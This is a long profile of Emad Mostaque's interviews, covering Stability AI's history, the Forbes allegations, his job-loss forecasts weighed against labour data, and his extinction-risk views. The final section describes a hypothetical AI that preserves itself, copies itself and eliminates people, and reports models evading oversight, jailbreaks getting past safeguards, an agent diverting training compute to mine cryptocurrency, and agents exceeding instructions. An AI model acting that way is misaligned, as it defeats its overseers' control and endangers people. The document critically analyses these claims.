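# Emad Mostaque on AI's future: his Moonshots appearances with Peter Diamandis and other interviews, 2022 to 2026

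## Who Mostaque is and where he has spoken

Emad Mostaque, born in 1983, is a British-Bangladeshi entrepreneur and former hedge fund manager. He co-founded Stability AI, the London company that backed the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ran it until March 2024. He then founded Intelligent Internet, which builds open AI for public services and individuals. In 2025 he published *The Last Economy*, a book on what happens to the economy when AI can do most mental work.

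Mostaque has given his views mostly in interviews. His main platform is Moonshots, the technology podcast of Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions. Diamandis also runs the Abundance Summit, a paid annual conference, and records some episodes there. Raoul Pal, a former hedge fund manager whose audience is investors, has also interviewed Mostaque several times. The interviews usually cover jobs, whether AI could wipe out humanity, and who should own it.

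Speakers in these conversations use some basic terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means an AI able to do most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at reaching its goals. The difference matters in practice. In early September 2026, one Moonshots episode covered a possible ban on superintelligence, and the next covered a declaration by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI had already arrived. An open model, whatever its ability, is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it.

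### Stability AI and the first interviews

Mostaque founded Stability AI with Cyrus Hodes, with whom he had worked in 2020 on a project to help governments use data against Covid-19. Stable Diffusion grew out of Latent Diffusion, a program written by researchers at two German universities, in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability offered them the computing power to develop it. The resulting model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, came out in August 2022. Mostaque told Diamandis that December that it had been trained on 2 billion images with their captions, about 100,000 gigabytes, and that training had produced a 1.6-gigabyte file that ran offline on a laptop.

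Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) based *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. They report that an employee of the hedge fund Coatue wrote to Mostaque about ten days after the first public test, and that within another ten days Mostaque told an associate he had an offer. On 19 September 2022, Coatue and the venture firm Lightspeed closed a $101 million round that valued the company at $1 billion, up from the $100 million at which smaller investors had valued it weeks before. At the launch party in October, Mostaque asked the crowd, "Is Stability hype or real?"

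Mostaque gave his first interviews around this time, and in most of them he was promoting something. Hard Fork (2022), a New York Times podcast, had him on four days after the party. Jim O'Shaughnessy, who hosted *Emad Mostaque — The Future of AI*, had just become executive chair of Stability's board. Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots, launched on 6 October 2022, and Mostaque was the guest on its sixteenth episode. In that episode, Moonshots (2022), Diamandis introduced him as a man pursuing a series of moonshots, praised the slogan on Stability's website and showed a chart, which Mostaque had sent him, of Stable Diffusion's popularity among programmers.

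In 2023, Mostaque made the case for small, widely available models on No Priors, a podcast that the investor Sarah Guo co-hosts, in *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI?* (2023). In May he gave the BBC an interview that focused on worst-case scenarios, which Mollman (2023) covered for Fortune in *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*. In June he appeared on an investment firm's podcast, in Delphi Ventures' *Emad Mostaque* (2023), and then joined Diamandis a second time for a half-hour episode, Moonshots' *Why AI Matters w/ Emad Mostaque* (2023). The notes to that episode directed listeners to Stability's latest release. The notes to Moonshots' *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?*, a live discussion on the social network X, directed them to the company's products.

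### The resignation

The company was in difficulty for much of this time. Mathews and Garfinkle reported, citing an unnamed source, that by the end of January 2023 the Coatue partner on Stability's board had told the company to find a new chief executive. Mostaque tried to raise another large round, at a valuation that Bloomberg put at about $4 billion, but found no investors. He disputes that anyone held formal talks about a valuation. Computing bills reduced the company's cash. Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by the cash position and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard earlier.

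Both investors gave up their places in the boardroom that autumn. On 24 October 2023 Coatue sent a letter demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company open talks on a sale. A month later Bergen and Metz (2023) made the pressure public in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*. Mostaque stayed because he held a majority of the votes and nobody could remove him. Joseph Jacks, another investor, defended him, telling Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue and Lightspeed had tried to push a founder out of his own company.

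Stability announced his resignation late on 22 March 2024, and he also left the board. Fortune (2024) reported the news in the context of quarrels with investors and waves of departures among senior staff. Mostaque gave a different reason in a post on X, which VentureBeat reproduced: "The concentration of power in AI is bad for us all." He added that he was stepping down to fix this. Moonshots EP 93, from the same month, covered the resignation and his turn to decentralised AI, which many parties build and run instead of a few large firms. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business." He said he had been thinking of leaving for about a month.

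These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Mostaque's worry about concentrated power predates March 2024, so he did not invent it as an excuse for leaving. In December 2022 he told Diamandis that the choice was between AI as a surveillance machine under corporate control and AI as open infrastructure. His majority also makes it likely that he chose the date himself. But he had run Stability for more than a year with that worry, so it does not explain why he left when he did. The failed fundraising, the investors' campaign and the loss of staff explain the timing much better.

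### From guest to panellist

His first project after Stability, before Intelligent Internet, was Schelling AI. The Sequence, a machine learning newsletter, described it as a combination of generative AI and Web3, meaning internet services that run on blockchains. His slogan for it was "You can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI," which he used in April 2024 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in *AI Power Wars* (2024).

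Diamandis kept inviting Mostaque after he no longer had a famous company to talk about, and did so more often. By the summer of 2026 Moonshots had a fixed panel, who call themselves the "mates": Diamandis, Salim Ismail, Dave Blundin and Alexander Wissner-Gross. Moonshots published show notes for eleven episodes between 18 August and 17 September 2026, and Mostaque is in five of them. He recorded all five within three weeks, and they total more than twelve hours. No other guest appears more than once. The notes still list him as a guest and link to his company, papers and book, but the conversation is no longer about him. He and the panel discuss the week's news, such as OpenAI's pause in training, the cost of robotaxis and a proof in fluid dynamics.

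The table gives his main appearances. Dates for August and September 2026 are recording dates, since Moonshots released EP 282 after EP 283.

| Date | Programme | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2022 | Hard Fork | Chief executive of Stability AI |
| Late 2022 | Raoul Pal | Chief executive of Stability AI |
| December 2022 | Moonshots EP 16 | Chief executive of Stability AI |
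| 16 February 2023 | No Priors | Chief executive of Stability AI |
| March 2023 | Raoul Pal | Chief executive of Stability AI |
| May 2023 | BBC interview | Chief executive of Stability AI |
| 13 June 2023 | Delphi Ventures podcast | Chief executive of Stability AI |
| 29 June 2023 | Moonshots EP 52 | Chief executive, weeks after the Forbes allegations |
| March 2024 | Moonshots EP 93 | Explaining his resignation |
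| 8 April 2024 | Bankless, *AI Power Wars* | Planning work on decentralised AI |
| April 2024 | Moonshots EP 96 and EP 98 | Planning work on decentralised AI |
| August 2024 | Moonshots EP 114 | Working on decentralised AI |
| February 2025 | Raoul Pal | Working on decentralised AI |
| July 2025 | Moonshots EP 184 | Founder of Intelligent Internet |
| October 2025 | Raoul Pal | Founder of Intelligent Internet and author |
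| Late 2025 | Moonshots EP 199, EP 211 and EP 214 | Founder of Intelligent Internet and author |
| 2026 | Abundance Summit | Speaker at Diamandis's conference |
| 20 August 2026 | Moonshots EP 282 | Guest on the news panel |
| 26 August 2026 | Moonshots EP 283 | Guest on the news panel |
| 4 September 2026 | Moonshots EP 286 | Guest on the news panel |
| 8 September 2026 | Moonshots EP 287 | Guest on the news panel |
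| 10 September 2026 | Moonshots EP 288 | Guest on the news panel |

### The conversations as evidence

Recorded conversations are good evidence of what Mostaque thought, or wanted an audience to think, on a given day, but much weaker evidence that the figures he mentions are right. He speaks quickly, without notes or references, and friendly hosts rarely ask him where a number comes from.

Some of the hosts also have their own interests. Diamandis is a partner in one of Mostaque's projects. The notes to three of the five episodes in the 2026 run invite applications to a new fund that Diamandis and Blundin have set up, so these two regular panellists gain if enthusiasm for new technology companies stays high. Pal's audience invests in digital assets, and Mostaque proposes a currency, Foundation Coin, to pay for public AI computing, so listeners he persuades could become buyers. These interests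 don't make a claim false, but they mean that the hosts' agreement adds little support for it.

Other interviewers approach AI differently. Liron Shapira hosts a debate programme on AI risk and thinks catastrophe is likely. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, follows the technology closely and asks how things would work. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. Mostaque's position tends to be better defined when he answers people like these, because they have a reason to look for weak steps in his argument.

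The transcript of EP 16 that circulates online is machine-generated and does not mark who is speaking. Its date, 21 December 2022, is doubtful because EP 18 came out the next day. Even a few weeks' difference can matter because Mostaque makes forecasts with deadlines. The conversation probably took place between 30 November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December, when France eliminated England from the World Cup. The speakers treat ChatGPT as brand new and still hope that England will win the tournament.

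### The Forbes allegations

In June 2023, Forbes published an investigation, based on more than 30 interviews, that accused Mostaque of exaggerating his record. He replied on his blog. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) presents both the accusations and his replies.

The most serious charge concerned credit for Stable Diffusion. Björn Ommer, the professor who led the original research, told Forbes that Stability had not even known of the program when his group created it: "They jumped on this wagon only later on." Mostaque answered that Stability had repeatedly described itself in public as one collaborator among several. EP 16 gives him some support. Six months before the article he told Diamandis that the first version was a community effort in which Stability had played an important part, and claimed the lead only for the second. Diamandis, in his introduction, had simply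 called it Stability's model. (The online transcript garbles this very passage, turning what must be "collaboration" into "oration".)

His answers to the other charges are weaker. According to Forbes, he told investors that UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank were partners. The last three had no record of a partnership with Stability, and UNESCO knew only of a Covid-19 data initiative from the company's early days. PetaPixel found no answer to this in his reply. His post linked such organisations to the Covid-19 project, but that is a much smaller claim than a partnership with an AI company. Forbes also reported that his pitch documents described Stability as "co-creating" Midjourney, a rival image generator whose founder recalled only a very small donation. Mostaque said the two had discussed joint products before Stability decided to work on its own, and that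 the documents had always listed Midjourney as independent.

Amazon's cloud service supplied Stability's computing. According to Forbes, Mostaque had spoken of an 80 percent discount, but a Stability spokesperson said the company had no special deal. Former employees told Forbes that Amazon had threatened to cut off access over millions in unpaid bills. Mostaque described a strategic alliance, with a computing cluster built to Stability's requirements, and acknowledged some "payment timing issues", which he said were over by August. A former employee later told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company paid its overdue bills only after Coatue and Lightspeed stepped in. Mostaque also partly conceded the charge about his education. He had claimed a bachelor's and a master's degree from Oxford, which grants the master's to its graduates without further study. He replied that he had missed his graduation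 ceremony, so technically he held neither, and that he had paid £60 to receive both by post.

In most of these cases the connection was real, and the dispute is over how large he made it sound. That is a reason to look for a second source when he names a partner, a customer or a government that has adopted his work. The dispute matters less for his arguments about the economy or AI risk, which readers can examine without relying on his word.

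A month after the Forbes article, Hodes sued Mostaque for fraud. According to Fortune (2023), Hodes alleged in the complaint that Mostaque had persuaded him that his 15 percent stake in Stability was worthless, while Mostaque was working on Stable Diffusion and holding undisclosed talks with venture firms. Hodes had sold the stake for $100. The company called the suit "without merit", and the case has not yet gone to trial.

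## Job loss and abundance: his forecasts and how they have fared

Mostaque expects AI to do most office work better than people within a few years, at almost no cost. He also thinks the people it replaces will find no other kind of paid work. He argued this at length in *The Last Economy* (August 2025) and in interviews promoting it.

### How the jobs go

He explained the mechanism most clearly to Shapira in April 2026, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. He said a company will press a button, and software will use an employee's chat logs, drafts, finished work and face to build a digital double that costs about $10 a month to run. The double can replace anyone who does their whole job through a keyboard, video and mouse. By his test, your job is at risk if you could do it from home during Covid. Five months earlier, in The Tea with Myriam François' *The Last Economy*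 (2025), he estimated the cost at about $1,000 a year, dropping quickly to $100.

Mostaque expects firms to adopt such a tool gradually, because employers dislike firing people. At first they stop hiring, which hurts graduates most, since experienced staff with AI can do the work that juniors used to do. In Impact Theory's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025), he told the host, Tom Bilyeu, that firms would lay people off in the next recession or other shock and never rehire them. He makes exceptions for public employees, union members with strong contracts, and performers such as Taylor Swift, whose audiences want a human.

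Robots come later because factories have to build them. Mostaque puts their cost at about $1.50 an hour. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, he based that figure on a $20,000 robot working around the clock. Leaving out the cost of electricity and repairs, those numbers imply a working life of about 13,300 hours, or a year and a half of continuous use.

When machines replaced muscle in earlier upheavals, workers could move to jobs that used their minds. Mostaque thinks AI removes that option, and told Shapira, "There is nowhere to retrain to." Labenz asked him about caring, teaching and mentoring, where many people would prefer a human even if a machine did the job well. Mostaque agreed that this work would survive, but doubted that enough money would reach the people doing it. This is a large concession, because it makes his argument depend less on what machines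 can do than on who will have money to pay for human company and care.

### The abundance trap

Mostaque calls the result the "abundance trap." Anything that consists mainly of thinking, such as a diagnosis or legal advice, becomes nearly free. This benefits everyone who needs it, but the people who used to sell it lose their wages. Because most households get their income from jobs, the abundance leaves people poor. Labenz gave the example of a patient who saves $99.90 by paying 10 cents for an AI consultation instead of $100 for a doctor, who loses the full $100. In the past, the patient would have spent the savings on something else, creating work for another person, but Mostaque expects AI to do most of that work too.

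He calls the difference in upkeep between people and machines the "metabolic rift". Chips need no food or housing and pay no taxes, and companies can deduct their cost. He thinks this also weakens the usual remedy for unemployment, which is for central banks to cut interest rates so that firms borrow and hire. He expects firms to rent more chips instead.

He argues that governments may miss the problem because they watch gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces. Corporate output can grow while households lose income. He told Bilyeu that cancer raises GDP and that curing it would lower it. Treatment does count as output, and Simon Kuznets, the economist who developed the measure, warned against using it to judge well-being. But it is doubtful that a cure would lower GDP, because cured patients go back to work and spend their money on other things.

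His alternative, MIND, has four parts:

- **Material** capital is wealth and scarce goods.
- **Intelligence** is knowledge and skill, which people can share without losing.
- **Network** is connections and trust.
- **Diversity** is the range of options a person or country has when conditions change.

Mostaque multiplies the four MIND scores instead of adding them, so a low score on one greatly reduces the result. A country that scores 5 on each gets 625, while one that scores 9, 9, 1 and 1 gets only 81, though both sets add up to 20. Trust and adaptability are hard to score because they have no natural unit. Mostaque told Bilyeu that a later piece would supply indicators. Without agreed scales, MIND is more a checklist than a replacement for GDP.

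Mostaque says the framework follows from the mathematics of generative AI. A model learns by reducing the gap between its predictions and the data, and he argues that people, firms and countries survive by reducing the gap between their predictions and reality. The analogy may be useful, but it contains no dates. When Bilyeu asked what the mathematics predicted, Mostaque repeated his initial claim that AI would model the world better than people and outcompete them.

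In October 2025 he also discussed a possible "deflationary shock" with Pal, in Raoul Pal: The Journey Man's *The Last Economy* (2025). In Mostaque's scheme, deflation, a general fall in prices, could happen because AI makes services cheaper and people without wages buy less. The United States has had nothing like it so far. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, put annual inflation at 3.7 percent.

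### The deadlines

Mostaque has been predicting when jobs will be lost to AI since 2023. At a Goldman Sachs symposium in London that year he said, "There's no programmers in five years." In July he told analysts at the bank UBS that most outsourced programmers in India would be gone within a year or two. That forecast was wrong. The deadline passed in mid-2025, and India's technology trade body, Nasscom, counted about 5.8 million workers in the industry early that year. In April 2026 he described to Shapira a possible future in which Indian companies win knowledge work from others because AI gives everyone perfect English.

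In August 2024 he gave Diamandis global figures of 300 million jobs at risk and 97 million created, according to a machine-made summary of Moonshots' *Humanoid Robots, the Job Market & Mass Automation*. The first matches a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The second matches the World Economic Forum's 2020 forecast that 97 million new roles might appear by 2025, against 85 million lost. Because the figures come from different studies of different periods, subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful net figure. If the summary is right, Mostaque still expected a good deal of new work in 2024, but he had dropped that idea by the time he spoke to Shapira.

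The thousand-day deadline comes from the book. ChatGPT was about 1,000 days old when he published it, and he predicted that most mental work would lose its economic value within another 1,000. He told François that he had extrapolated from the length of task an AI could handle, which he said had grown from about ten seconds at the start of 2025 to seven hours that November. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measured a much slower rise, from about one hour to just under three for the best models. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it.

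Mostaque has since given the remaining time in several ways:

| Statement | Counted from | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days, *The Last Economy* | 26 August 2025 | 22 May 2028 |
| 1,000 days, Impact Theory | 16 September 2025 | 12 June 2028 |
| "900 days or so", The Tea | 21 November 2025 | 9 May 2028 |
| 800 days | March 2026 | 9 May to 8 June 2028 |
| "A thousand days", Beyond Tomorrow | 9 July 2026 | 4 April 2029 |

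The first four agree to within about a month, so he was counting down to a fixed date. The last comes from the opening clip of The Beyond Tomorrow Podcast's *AI Will END Democracy, And We Aren't Going To Stop it* (2026), where he says, "A thousand days for your job to be economically irrelevant." He probably did not mean to start a new count, since the clip gives no starting date and the line sounds like the book's slogan.

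Mostaque's June 2028 date is clearer than his account of what should happen by then. When François took the deadline for a point of no return, he corrected her and said it concerned the value of people's work. By then, he said, AI will do any screen-based job better than a person. That means workers "can be replaced," not that employers will replace them all, so low unemployment in 2028 would not refute his forecast.

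One of his shorter-term forecasts has failed. In September 2025 he told Bilyeu that AI would do almost all screen-based jobs better than people within about six months, which meant by about March 2026. In April 2026 he told Shapira that it would take another "year or two".

### Programmers

To support his forecast about programmers, Mostaque said that AI already wrote 41 percent of new code on GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* repeated the figure. It probably derives from GitHub's statistics on Copilot, its AI coding assistant, which covered only code by people who used the tool. In June 2022 GitHub said that Copilot wrote nearly 40 percent of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where users had switched it on. In February 2023 it put the average share at 46 percent. Copilot then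 had about a million users, compared with GitHub's 100 million.

Mostaque's statistic was much less accurate than his sense of where programming was heading. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) draws on a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Each engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Mostaque meant that programmers would stop typing code, he was close to right about the leading AI companies, but two years early.

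But those companies still employ engineers, who now mostly direct and review the work. Two studies from 2026 help to explain why. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled it, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan (2026) covered in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. People still have to decide what to build, check it and get it to customers.

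A firm that gets twice the output per developer could also employ half as many, so these studies don't show that developers' jobs are safe. The United States had about 1.9 million software developers and testers in 2024, and government forecasters expected that number to grow 15 percent by 2034. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that professional and business services, the sector that includes computer consultancies, added jobs in October. The whole profession would have to disappear by 2028 for Mostaque's forecast to come true as he worded it.

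### Unemployment

In 2023, Shapira bet that US unemployment would rise by at least two points within a year or two, and he lost. In April 2026 he added two points to the latest rate, 4.4 percent for February, and asked Mostaque whether unemployment would reach at least 6.4 percent by April 2028. Mostaque answered, "I think it'll be six point four percent," and said the rate for young graduates would be at least five points higher, which would put it at 11.4 percent or more. Shapira then guessed 13 percent for the whole workforce. Mostaque would not go that high because he expected the Trump administration to do everything it could to prevent it.

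Unemployment has since fallen. Rainey gives 4.0 percent for November 2026, so the rate must rise by 2.4 points in 17 months, or about four million more unemployed people. The low rate hides some weakness. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the labour force, which counts only people who have work or are looking for it, shrank by a million over the year. But even if AI had driven out all those people and the statistics counted them as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6 percent. The sectors that lost jobs also do not fit his account, because they included restaurants, hotels, transport and warehousing, where most people cannot work from behind a screen.

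The job market for young graduates is his best evidence. The New York Fed put unemployment among recent graduates at about 5.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* gives 5.6 percent, against 4.2 percent for all workers. Graduates usually have lower unemployment than the wider workforce, so this gap of about a point and a half is unusual, though it is far from five points. Mostaque cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI.

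Other researchers point to causes other than AI. Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points to weak hiring in all industries, including those where AI matters little. Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*. Managers find it hard to train beginners remotely, so they hire fewer of them. The researchers also note that the rise began before generative AI spread. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate, since the jobs people can do from home are the ones Mostaque expects AI to take. He also predicts a hiring freeze without mass dismissals in the first stage. But the timing and breadth of the slowdown suggest that AI is at most a minor cause so far.

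### Will computing power stay scarce?

The economist Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything. He argued this in a 2024 Noahpinion essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he republished with clarifications in 2026. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do.

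In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can run an AI doctor for an hour and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200 in that hour. The same unit could instead run an AI engineer and produce $2,000. Society gains $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the human does nothing. The human therefore gets the job despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI doctor, because the computing power produces more value in engineering.

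This works only while computing power is expensive. At $2,000 a unit, no patient would pay for the AI doctor. At $900, the AI appointment leaves the patient $100 better off, so the human has to charge less than $100 to compete. Below $800, the human cannot compete at any wage.

Smith doubts that the price would fall that far. He argues that cheap AI makes society richer, and that a richer society finds new uses for AI and bids its price back up. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also predicts that demand will grow faster than costs fall. Mostaque expects demand to level off. He told Shapira that he struggles to use more than a billion tokens (the word fragments that AI models read and write) a day, and that each piece of work needs fewer of them every year. He also thinks the world already has enough computing power for superintelligence. But one person's limit is weak evidence about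 total demand, especially once companies run agents that nobody has to supervise.

The evidence on Mostaque's price claims is mixed. He told Shapira that the price per token falls by ten to a hundred times a year. Labenz compared OpenAI's list prices, which fell from $60 per million tokens for the original GPT-3 in 2020 to about $1.25 for text sent to GPT-5 in 2025. This 48-fold drop over five years works out to a little more than half each year. The price of text that the model writes fell only sixfold, to $10. Mostaque's figure fits better for a fixed level of ability than for the best models. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the test. At GPT-5's list price, the $10 a month that Mostaque allows for a digital double would buy 8 million tokens of reading if it wrote nothing, which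 is less than he can use in 15 minutes.

Smith admits that his argument holds only if computing power is scarce in a way that does not also hurt people, and data centres compete with people for energy and land. Horses were still good at pulling things after cars arrived, but their owners had better uses for the land and labour that horses needed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if the resources that keep one person alive could produce more work if used to run AI, a human's comparative advantage exists "only in theory". Smith wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

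Even if Smith is right about jobs, workers could still be worse off. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that people can stay employed while their pay falls, beginners can't get hired, and the owners of capital take most of the gains. Unemployment figures would show little of this.

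## Extinction risk, timelines and whether to slow down

Mostaque puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50 percent, and he thinks this is a greater danger than job loss. People who follow AI call such an estimate P(doom), though some also count the collapse of civilisation as doom. Mostaque has warned about the risk since early 2023, when he wanted AI companies to pause, but he now thinks it is too late for that.

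### From the open letters to a coin toss

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter on AI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a halt if the companies refused. Kahn (2023) named Mostaque among more than 1,100 early signatories, along with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

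Mostaque later told Shapira that he signed because AI was moving too fast and nobody was discussing it. A week after the letter came out, he talked about it with Diamandis in the Moonshots episode *Stability AI Founder* (2023), subtitled "Halting AI Training is Hyper-Critical For Our Security." The pause would have barely affected his own company, since Stability had no model close to GPT-4. He has said he thinks he and Musk were the only chief executives of AI companies to sign, but the blogger Zvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, lists Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, among the signatories.

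In May 2023 Mostaque sounded calmer. He told the BBC, in the interview that Mollman covered, that he expected something like the film *Her*, in which AI companions lose interest in people and leave. Humans would seem "a bit boring" to them. In the worst case, he said, AI would copy itself widely and control humanity. At the end of that month he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. The two positions were compatible, because someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it.

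By December 2024 he had moved to 50 percent. Labenz asked him about the figure, which he had just posted on X, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. Mostaque said it covered an indefinite period, which makes it a much weaker claim than 50 percent within a decade. He added that the risk was probably higher without AI, because people were already doing badly at holding the world together, so he was not saying that AI had added 50 percentage points of risk to a safe world.

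He gave the same figure in April 2026 on Shapira's programme, Doom Debates. Mostaque said he had reached 50 percent "a couple of years ago" and linked it to his decision to leave Stability. He repeated the figure in May in *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), where he traced his alarm to realising that models would soon match people at almost any single task.

### His case for 50 percent

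Shapira distinguished whether AI could kill everyone from whether it would. Mostaque called the first "definite", so his 50 percent estimate applies only to the second.

Mostaque does not think an AI would need vast intelligence to be dangerous. When Shapira asked him to imagine one with an IQ of 1,000, he said he didn't know what that would mean. He worries more about an AI that is as clever as a capable person but never tired or inconsistent. It could earn money, persuade people and pay them to do what it could not do itself. He compared such an AI with Nazi Germany, which in his view did so much harm because it worked like a machine, not because Germans were cleverer than their enemies. Shapira pointed out that humans still have more power than AIs. A government, he said, could pay Anthropic a trillion dollars to switch off its coding agent for a year, and the agent could not prevent it.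 Mostaque agreed, but expects AIs eventually to beat any group of humans.

Mostaque has good evidence about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But a persuasive AI would still need some physical means of killing people. Mostaque's favourite example is a bad software update to a billion robots. He told Shapira that factories might make 100 million robots a year after a few years of growth, and at that rate a billion would take ten years. In 2024 he admitted to Labenz that wiping out humanity is "quite difficult in many ways" without billions of robots, and that biological weapons would take more deliberate effort.

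He thinks AI might want to do it because of how companies train models. He says models go to school but have no home, so they learn facts and skills without values. They also learn to imitate every kind of person in their training data. Later training teaches them to behave politely but doesn't remove the other characters. His evidence is that people keep getting past the safeguards. One of them, Pliny the Liberator, usually needs only a few hours with a new model, and Mostaque said he might lower his estimate if Pliny ever failed.

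This argument has two weak points. First, companies do try to teach values, and Labenz mentioned Anthropic's efforts to give its models a good character. Second, when Pliny gets a model to play a villain, the model is doing what a human asked. That is evidence that people can misuse AI, but much weaker evidence that an AI would adopt a murderous goal by itself, as happens in Mostaque's main scenario.

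In that scenario, a company builds a capable AI for some ordinary purpose. The AI acts to keep itself running and copies itself to other machines. Because people could still switch it off or build a rival, it gets rid of them. Shapira played the sceptic and said that faults so far had been small compared with the benefits. He gave the example of a model that OpenAI had accidentally rewarded for using a calculator, which did pointless sums in the background but was still very useful. Mostaque replied that models hide and evade more as they become more capable, and pointed to Anthropic's safety reports.

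Those reports support the early steps better than the last one. A model that resists being switched off in a test is a warning, but Mostaque only asserts that a more capable one would go on to kill everyone. He gives no probability for any step, so the 50 percent is not a calculation. He said as much in *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, a debate on the physicist Brian Keating's podcast Into the Impossible, where he called P(doom) a shorthand for how worried he is and a way to start a conversation.

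He also asserts that the outcome will be either extinction or utopia, with little in between. Someone who sees only two possibilities and can't tell which is more likely will naturally say 50 percent. But the abundance trap he predicts is neither, since people survive it but end up poor. Shapira did not press him on this, perhaps because Shapira's own estimate is also 50 percent.

### The incidents he cites

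Mostaque told Shapira that an AI at Alibaba had diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency so that it could keep itself going, but said he did not know whether this was true. Most of the story is accurate. Researchers working with Alibaba on a coding agent called ROME reported that a firewall had flagged unusual traffic from their training servers. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the team's chips for mining, though nobody had told it to. The researchers described this as a side effect of training it to use tools. They did not report that it was trying to survive, which is the detail Mostaque's scenario depends on.

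Mostaque's other example, that Germany closed its nuclear power stations because it had found Stuxnet in them, is wrong. Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The German government shut eight reactors after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 and passed a law to phase out the others, the last three of which closed in April 2023. The operator of one German plant, Gundremmingen, did find malware there in 2016, but it was a common kind, not Stuxnet. Mostaque had just told Shapira that he studied Stuxnet closely as an analyst, so his examples are worth checking even in areas he claims to know.

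The Moonshots notes for 8 September 2026 list a better example, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. An incident in which agents go beyond their instructions supports Mostaque's general worry about control, but not his claim that they will want to outlive us.

### When he expects it

Mostaque expects "takeoff", the point at which AI begins to advance or spread too fast for people to control, between now and the next few years. He has given other dates for related events:

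| Forecast | Where he gave it | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | Doom Debates, April 2026 | 2026 to about 2029 |
| AI goes well beyond the best human minds | Doom Debates, April 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| AGI arrives | Beyond Tomorrow, July 2026 (website's summary only) | 2029 to 2030 |
| AGI is already here | Into the Impossible, summer 2026 | Already passed |
| First AI presidents | Beyond Tomorrow, July 2026 | 2036 to 2046 |
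| Democracy ends | Beyond Tomorrow, July 2026 | By 2036 to 2046 |
| AI runs every country | Beyond Tomorrow, July 2026 | By 2056 to 2066 |

The two AGI dates conflict partly because he changes the definition. On Into the Impossible he defined AGI as an AI that you can't distinguish from a human worker through a screen, which is a lower bar than most definitions set. His view of how AGI would arrive has changed less. According to a machine-made summary of Moonshots EP 96, *AI Panel Discussion*, he said in April 2024 that language models alone would not reach AGI and would need other components for memory and planning. Two years later he told Shapira that small models working together, with lasting memory, would be enough for takeoff.

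Yampolskiy expects faster progress. Mostaque compared today's AI to bacteria that are turning into viruses, and Yampolskiy objected that this suggested slow evolution. He said that AI systems will soon design their own successors, and that a year of progress will then take a month.

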